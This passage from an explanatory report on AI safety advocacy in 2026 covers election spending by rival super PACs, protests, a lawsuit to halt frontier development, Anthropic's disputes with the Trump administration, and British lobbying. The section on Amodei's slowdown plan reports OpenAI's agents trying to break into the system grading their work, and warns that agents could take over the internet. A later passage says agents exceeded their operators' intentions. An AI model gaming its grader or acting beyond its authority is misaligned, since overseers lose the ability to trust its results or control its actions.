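Governor Hochul could weaken the RAISE Act because its sponsors needed her signature. But safety advocates don't need an official's permission to back candidates, protest or sue, and by 2026 they were doing all three. They put the most money into elections, partly because the AI industry had already started spending on them.

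### Two rival networks

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of candidates. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. The network supports light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

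*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. It built a huge fund, gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties, and punished candidates who wanted regulation it disliked.

Safety advocates answered with a network called Public First. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads its Democratic super PAC, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks this spending. Another super PAC in the network supports Republicans. The network's central non-profit, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that a quarter of the $80 million arrived in ten days in June. The organisers attribute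 this to anger at the industry's spending.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. With the first gift, Anthropic (2026) warned of misuse and of AI systems that act outside their users' control. Anthropic (2026) said in July that the group may use the money for public education and policy work but not to influence any candidate's election. The money can still help the group's campaigns indirectly, because using it for policy work leaves more of the group's other money for campaigns. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found from election filings that Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs.

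The safety side spent more on candidates than the industry's side. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) attributes $44.4 million to groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million to their opponents, based on filings up to 6 November. But taking so much money from an AI company invites doubts about the safety side's motives. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic's gifts and those of OpenAI's executives as parts of one effort by people who stand to profit from how governments regulate AI. Vance had voiced a similar suspicion in Paris about companies that ask for safety rules.

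### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its main target. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million on attacks, and Public First's Democratic arm was starting to spend $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the vote in June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

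Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had succeeded in defeating Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little in policy. Public First lost despite outspending Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money across the 35 elections held so far.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The industry's later behaviour supports him, although a defeated candidate has good reason to look for a bright side. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in the bank. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Curi's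 *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

This retreat may have been worth more to advocates than Bores's seat. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gives to candidates of both parties, told Curi that he got involved because politicians might keep quiet about AI if a rich group was ready to target them. By the autumn, candidates were clearly speaking out. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight is openly partisan, and its count includes attacks on billionaires that have little to do with AI risk. Still, campaigns usually test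 a message before they pay to broadcast it, so many of them must have expected this one to win votes.

### The results of 3 November 2026

Democrats won back control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. On paper, the groups that wanted AI regulation did very well.

| Group | Who is behind it | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans | Backed candidates of both parties who favour light regulation | Lost three competitive races, all with Republicans, and won mostly in safe seats |
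| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other donors | Backed candidates of both parties who favour safeguards | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and two unions for teachers and academics | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Veterans of Democratic campaigns | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

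It is hard to tell from these results how much AI mattered. White (2026) explains in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that super PACs can easily raise their success rate, and earn goodwill, by giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. During the primaries, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had already won. Competitive races are a better test, and by White's count on the morning after the election, the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve that were decided.

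Party explains most of the pattern in those races. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly opposed Republicans in a year when Republicans were losing across the country, and both groups count the defeat of Ohio senator Jon Husted as a win. Florida's 25th district, where each network had a candidate, fits this pattern. The industry's candidate, a Democrat, won, and the safety network's candidate, a Republican, lost. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

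The advertisements make it even harder to infer voters' views on AI from the result. Koltai and colleagues at Bellingcat, an investigative group, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI, so a candidate could win with their help without promising the public anything about it. Both networks also praised Trump to some voters and attacked him to others.

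In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that larger shares named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit from a stronger claim. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56 per cent may include voters angry about electricity bills as well as voters afraid of losing control of AI.

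Advocates gained a few well-informed legislators. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's support. But an AI bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future pointed out during the campaign, so it will need Republican support. Public First had tried to build support in both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

### Protests and hunger strikes

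Some advocates tried to build a mass movement instead, because they thought the field had relied too much on private access to officials. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, supported this view in a 2025 report. It found most AI safety advocacy "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", as quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The group's researchers argued that a social movement could press governments and companies to be as cautious as the public wanted.

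The public seemed receptive. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. Persuading people to protest was much harder. PauseAI's protests were often very small, and Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, thought this was because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

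In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. They addressed their demands to companies, not governments. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had attended a short PauseAI protest and thought a company could ignore it too easily. Trazzi is encouraged by polls in favour of regulation and by the attention his fast received in the press and online. The polls and attention are evidence that people were willing to listen, but not that any company changed its plans.

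A movement's "radical flank" is the part that goes further than most of its members would. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, says a radical flank can help moderates by drawing attention to the issue, or damage the whole movement, especially if someone turns to violence. Her example of a helpful one is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group itself said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won real changes in policy.

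AI safety advocates may not be able to repeat this. The British government already knew how to insulate a house, and the moderate groups wanted roughly what the radicals wanted. People who worry about AI want very different things, from protection for screenwriters to a ban on superintelligence, and Rogers is not sure they could agree on a single goal. There is also a real risk of violence. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat reportedly made by a senior member of Stop AI, another protest group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

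Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers to look back to the campaign against the slave trade. A small group that included former slaves, members of parliament, lawyers and religious leaders lobbied legislators while building public support. Because the trade was deeply embedded in the economy, they needed 20 years to end the British slave trade and another three decades to abolish slavery itself. That is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

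### New allies, with other concerns

The largest public revolt against the AI industry in 2026 was over data centres. On election day, voters went against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Those votes probably constrained AI companies more than any protest about superintelligence did, but they had little to do with catastrophic risk. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre being built in their area, mainly because of its effects on the environment and their quality of life. A company that loses a site in Ohio can try to build in another state and train the same model there.

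To win large numbers of voters, campaigns had to start from concerns like these. According to Tech Oversight, the most common theme in Democratic advertisements was Big Tech's link to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, while others promised to protect children or attacked the use of AI to deny health care claims.

The unions that helped fund Guardrails Alliance brought in a further concern. Gage calls such groups AI populists and says they believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. This differs from the worry about loss of control, because an AI system that can escape human direction is dangerous whether a billionaire or an elected government owns it. AI populists and people worried about loss of control can still agree on rules for AI companies and on keeping the companies' money out of politics. They would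 have more trouble agreeing on a publicly owned project to build superintelligence.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that people with a poor grasp of the subject would overwhelm any alliance with the wider anti-AI movement. He says the two sides can barely agree on the facts about data centres' water use, for example. PauseAI's American branch, by contrast, welcomes anyone who accepts its proposals, whatever their reasons. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, was more worried about party politics. He told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that the AI movement had to avoid this "at all costs".

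The 2026 campaign probably made that harder. Shaunna Thomas, who directs Guardrails Alliance, described opposition to the Republican leadership on AI as "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into". Some Democrats objected to her group's tactics because it also opposed members of their own party, which might help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. By then Trump's allies were attacking Anthropic and the safety advocates around it. Republican voters dislike data centres too, so the issue need not become partisan, but the groups with the best election records in 2026 had worked almost entirely for one side.

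### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the election, four non-profits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the four as Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

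Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices it alleges are unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. The headline of Public Citizen's announcement mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks, but the case is also about loss of control.

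The plaintiffs took much of their evidence from the companies. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own admissions that their technology could one day destroy humanity. Such warnings helped put AI risk on Rishi Sunak's agenda in 2023. The plaintiffs now use them to argue that the companies are on an "unlawful path to disaster".

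A complete freeze seems unlikely. No federal or Californian statute bans the development of superintelligence, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that a general law on business practices covers it. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm is a catastrophe that has not happened. Attorney General Bonta, who sued OpenAI four days later, does not have to show a loss of his own and can point to a specific attack on a company.

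The non-profits are nevertheless asking for more than advocates have won from any legislature. An injunction would bind five of the leading developers and cover models they use only internally. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could also demand internal documents about those risks. When Bot Mutiny reported on the suit on 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

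## How did Anthropic deal with the Trump administration?

Anthropic supported some of the Trump administration's plans, publicly opposed others, and took the administration to court. This mix of cooperation and opposition is unusually well documented, because the company usually published its reasons and judges have examined part of the dispute. Anthropic also gave $40 million to the main network campaigning for AI safeguards, although it is one of the five developers that the non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop.

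### A company that asks for rules

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why people who feared AI would build it. They hoped that a successful company with careful habits would push its competitors to adopt the same habits, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. He admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads the industry, but that leading makes the whole field move faster.

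People who count Anthropic as a safety advocate can point to its research on misalignment, its published risk reports and its requests for binding law. Others see a company building the technology it warns about. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who says he worked on training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly in 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

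Anthropic also benefits from several of the policies it recommends. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. A large company can afford to comply with safety rules more easily than a small one, and a bank or a hospital may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. These benefits don't make the policies wrong, but they make Anthropic's support for them weak evidence of its motives. Decisions that lost it money or favour are better evidence.

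### Agreement and disagreement in 2025

Anthropic agreed with the administration most readily about electricity. In its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, it asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Amodei attended Trump's energy summit in Pennsylvania that July. More power stations don't make a model safer, but Anthropic argued that powerful AI was coming anyway and that the United States should build it first, which the administration also believed.

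The two sides also shared a goal on chips but didn't always agree on policy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei defended the controls in an essay and told ChinaTalk that people who had not followed the technology closely were misreading an ongoing fall in costs. In a later paper on two possible outcomes for 2028, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to computing power and noted that many people in Congress and the administration had championed such controls. But when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

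Anthropic and the administration first clashed openly over state AI laws. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on such laws, Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the moratorium was far too blunt. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard that would require developers to publish how they test for serious risks. In September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, saying it would have preferred a federal law but AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one.

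Anthropic had been less supportive of SB 1047 the year before. It had asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred, and to drop plans for a new regulator. After they made many of the changes it wanted, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse SB 1047 as it later endorsed California's second, weaker bill.

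### The quarrel with David Sacks

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay admitting that he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

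Amodei answered a week later with a long statement, mostly about where he and the administration agreed. He mentioned Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan, its work with the Pentagon and its support for expanding the energy supply. He also quoted Vice President Vance on pursuing AI's benefits while limiting its harms. But he did not give way on state laws, pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

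Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role in SB 53. The bill came from Wiener, its advocacy sponsors and the governor's own experts, and Anthropic endorsed it only three weeks before Newsom signed it. The exemption for smaller developers also weakens his complaint about start-ups, because the law's main duties fall on Anthropic and a handful of its largest rivals. But even with the exemption, the law places very little burden on Anthropic, because it requires large developers to publish plans they already have.

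### The Pentagon's demand for every lawful use

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company allowed the armed forces to use its Claude models for intelligence analysis, planning and many other purposes, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that suppliers accept all lawful uses of their models.

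Amodei wanted the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He defended the surveillance limit by arguing that the law had fallen behind, since the government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but they objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

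Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He threatened either to compel the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, or to label it a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

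Congress created the supply-chain powers mainly to keep out equipment that an adversary might sabotage. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, which disagreed.

| Court | Ruling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Struck down one designation | Judge Rita Lin found unlawful retaliation for criticising the government |
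| Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | Upheld the other by 2 to 1 | The Pentagon had enough evidence of a national security risk |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). At the federal appeals court in Washington, the majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

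The majority accepted that a restriction on how customers use a model can count as a security risk. That is awkward for advocates who had presented safety as a form of reliability. A model that refuses certain tasks may seem dependable to a bank, but a commander who cannot predict when it will refuse has a reason to call it unreliable.

The appeals ruling restricts both the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. By 11 September, two weeks after Lin's decision and before the appeals ruling, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

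On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

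### A weaker promise about its own models

Anthropic changed its safety policy the same week it refused Hegseth. Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of danger unless it already had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. The new policy commits Anthropic to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. The company would delay development if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

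Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress in Washington. In 2023 it had hoped that its policy would be a model for regulation. When none came, the company concluded that it could not bear the burden alone.

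This was a loss, because outsiders could compare the old promise with what Anthropic did, while the new one depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether it leads the race and how much risk is significant. The risk reports give outsiders something else to check, and METR used one to argue that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

### A power that Anthropic had asked for

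By June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and a legal power for government to block dangerous releases. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency laws and chip controls had been all that felt possible earlier, but were no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) pointed out that nobody in Washington was seriously considering anything so strict, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

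Two days after he published the essay, the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

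The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that no tester had found a universal way around the safeguards.

Anthropic stood by Amodei's request, telling reporters that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law, which had previously governed transfers of sensitive technology, not the mere use of a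 model. The government let Anthropic restore access to the models from 1 July, according to Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

The episode showed that an administration opposed to regulation could still stop a model overnight. It also showed why Anthropic wanted that power written into law. Without published criteria, no one outside the government, including Anthropic, could tell whether officials had found a serious danger or overreacted.

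### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, a considerable change from his position in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. He had allowed for a slight slowdown at most, if chip controls first put those countries far enough behind.

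In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

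He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them for signs of misalignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were worth studying, and that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

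- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. Otherwise nobody could verify that a company had slowed down.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them. Amodei wanted Washington to keep its export controls while it negotiated with China.

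Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators. It made the rest conditional on rivals joining in, which fits the policy it had adopted in February. Coordination could also break competition law, because companies that jointly limit what they produce may be acting as a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large developers' request for an exemption from that law a ruse.

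Sam Altman endorsed the plan within hours, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman accepted that safety measures would slow progress. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the Associated Press describes his view of AI's future as more optimistic and reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. A voluntary agreement would be fragile without Meta, since every company that slowed down would worry about Meta continuing at full speed.

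Trump was much more hostile. He had already rejected the idea as a gift to China, and on 14 September he called its premise a "sick conspiracy", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ. His slogan was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei had tried to answer the objection about China by promising that pacing would preserve the American lead. But he was still asking the administration to give up some of that lead for safety, and Trump's aim was the lead itself.

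In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of frontier development. He still thought a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable.

### Cooperation and investigation in the autumn

Trump's insults did not end the relationship. On 29 September, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined five other companies in signing the White House Accord with him. Amodei welcomed the accord for promoting industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also praised the White House for agreeing to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

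In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

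The commission had also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had a much warmer relationship with the administration, and it said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands for testimony. This weakens the suspicion that it was retaliating against Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. The demands were unexpected from a government whose AI Action Plan had told the same commission to review old investigations for burdens on innovation. Like California's attorney general, the commission relied on general consumer law and needed no new frontier AI statute to demand documents that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private.

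### Principle, self-interest or retreat?

Amodei says Anthropic supports the government where it agrees and says so where it doesn't. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence for this. Anthropic could have kept its contract by accepting the term "lawful use", and the officials it was negotiating with said they did not even want the uses it objected to. It refused, lost government customers and spent months in court. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because the $200 million contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size and the publicity brought Claude many new users. But the designation threatened its business with defence contractors, and Amodei could not have known that the public would take his side.

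The two limits he defended were only partly related to loss of control. Keeping a human involved in decisions to kill addresses some of that risk, but mass surveillance is a danger from people whose AI obeys them perfectly. Anthropic took its greatest risk over how a government would use its models rather than whether anyone could control them.

Sacks's theory of regulatory capture does not explain this behaviour well, since a company that hopes to write the rules would normally try to please the officials who make them. Self-interest explains the slowdown plan better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that applies to every company helps the one in the lead. Amodei promised that developers would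 gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects the comparison between METR and bank examiners, because banks obey their examiners out of fear of government penalties. Anthropic's proposed legislation partly addresses this objection, since a statute could impose such penalties, but it was still only an outline in early December.

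Commercial pressure is most visible in the February policy. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop because keeping it would have meant falling behind its rivals, as Kaplan said fairly openly. The company has turned down money at other times. It says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though that decision also weakened possible competitors and did not slow Anthropic's own research. On the available record, Anthropic resisted strong pressure over what customers could do with its models, but made its promises about how fast it would build them depend on what its rivals did.

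Some of these quarrels hurt other advocates. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI in April suggests that ties to Anthropic could by then count against a safety expert in Washington, even one who had come to run the government's own tests.

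## How did advocates adapt in Britain and the European Union?

Safety advocates in Europe had two assets that their American colleagues lacked. Britain had a well-funded expert institute that ministers wanted to keep, and the European Union had passed a binding law on frontier models in 2024, before governments began to put AI opportunity first. British advocates spent 2025 and 2026 trying to get a law as well, while advocates in Brussels worked on how companies would have to comply with the EU's law.

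### Britain keeps its institute and puts off its law

In its 2024 manifesto, Keir Starmer's Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The AI Opportunities Action Plan came first, in January 2025. Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. Its 50 recommendations were mostly about data centres, public data and faster adoption of AI, but one was to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute. The government accepted all 50.

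The government repeatedly delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed it to stay close to the Trump administration. A year later, the government told the House of Lords that it would legislate where necessary but "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The institute continued its work on loss of control after Peter Kyle renamed it in February 2025, even though his announcement focused on weapons and crime. That July it launched the Alignment Project, which offered about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human direction. It also kept testing models, and in May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In September the AI minister gave Parliament that figure in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) and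 described how AI agents had exceeded their operators' intentions over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported such incidents.

### Quiet advice and blunt lobbying

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Whittlestone works, mainly advises officials. In June 2024 it proposed that Britain set up a system for reporting AI incidents, like those already used in aviation and medicine. By November 2026 a Commons committee and the prime minister were both asking for prompt incident reports. The centre may have contributed to this, but several American states and the EU had reporting rules by then, and expert advice given in private leaves little evidence.

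ControlAI took a much more public approach. In December 2024 it began writing to members of parliament and peers it had never met. Its staff briefed those who replied, then asked each to sign a statement. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour), the group's leaders argue that most politicians have never heard the danger described in plain terms. The leaders talk only about the risk that superintelligence will cause human extinction, because they think people with a vague dislike of AI will settle for half-measures.

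ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is more accommodating than this suggests. It mentions extinction, but it also praises specialised AI for boosting growth, describes superintelligence as a threat to national security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It does not ask for a ban. Politicians who favour growth could sign it comfortably, and quite a few did. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and compares the campaign with several older ones.

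| Campaign and starting year | Support from politicians | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 signed the statement | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (2020) | 246 backed the bill | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership (2011) | 87 MPs signed | About 12 months | 3 to 5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law (2005) | 412 signed a parliamentary motion | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 |

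On these figures, ControlAI gained about 31 signatures for each year of one employee's work, and nearly half the unconvinced politicians it met went on to sign. But the comparison overstates the group's success. It was made by members of an organisation that ControlAI staff helped to found, who declare this conflict of interest. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in devolved legislatures and the other 93 are split about equally between the Commons and the Lords, so fewer than 50 are MPs. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in less time, though it had a sympathetic press and a well-known cause.

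The financial cost is less clear. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes the group's budget only as small compared to the scale of the problem, and puts its staff at fewer than 15. Miotti and colleagues want $50 million a year, which they think would give them about a 10 per cent chance of winning an international ban. They put the chance at about 30 per cent with $500 million. Nobody has run enough campaigns of this kind to check these estimates.

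ControlAI also had far less contact with ministers than the companies did. From official records covering late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. This mattered because ministers introduce government bills, and the supporters ControlAI was winning over were backbenchers.

### From signatures to a bill

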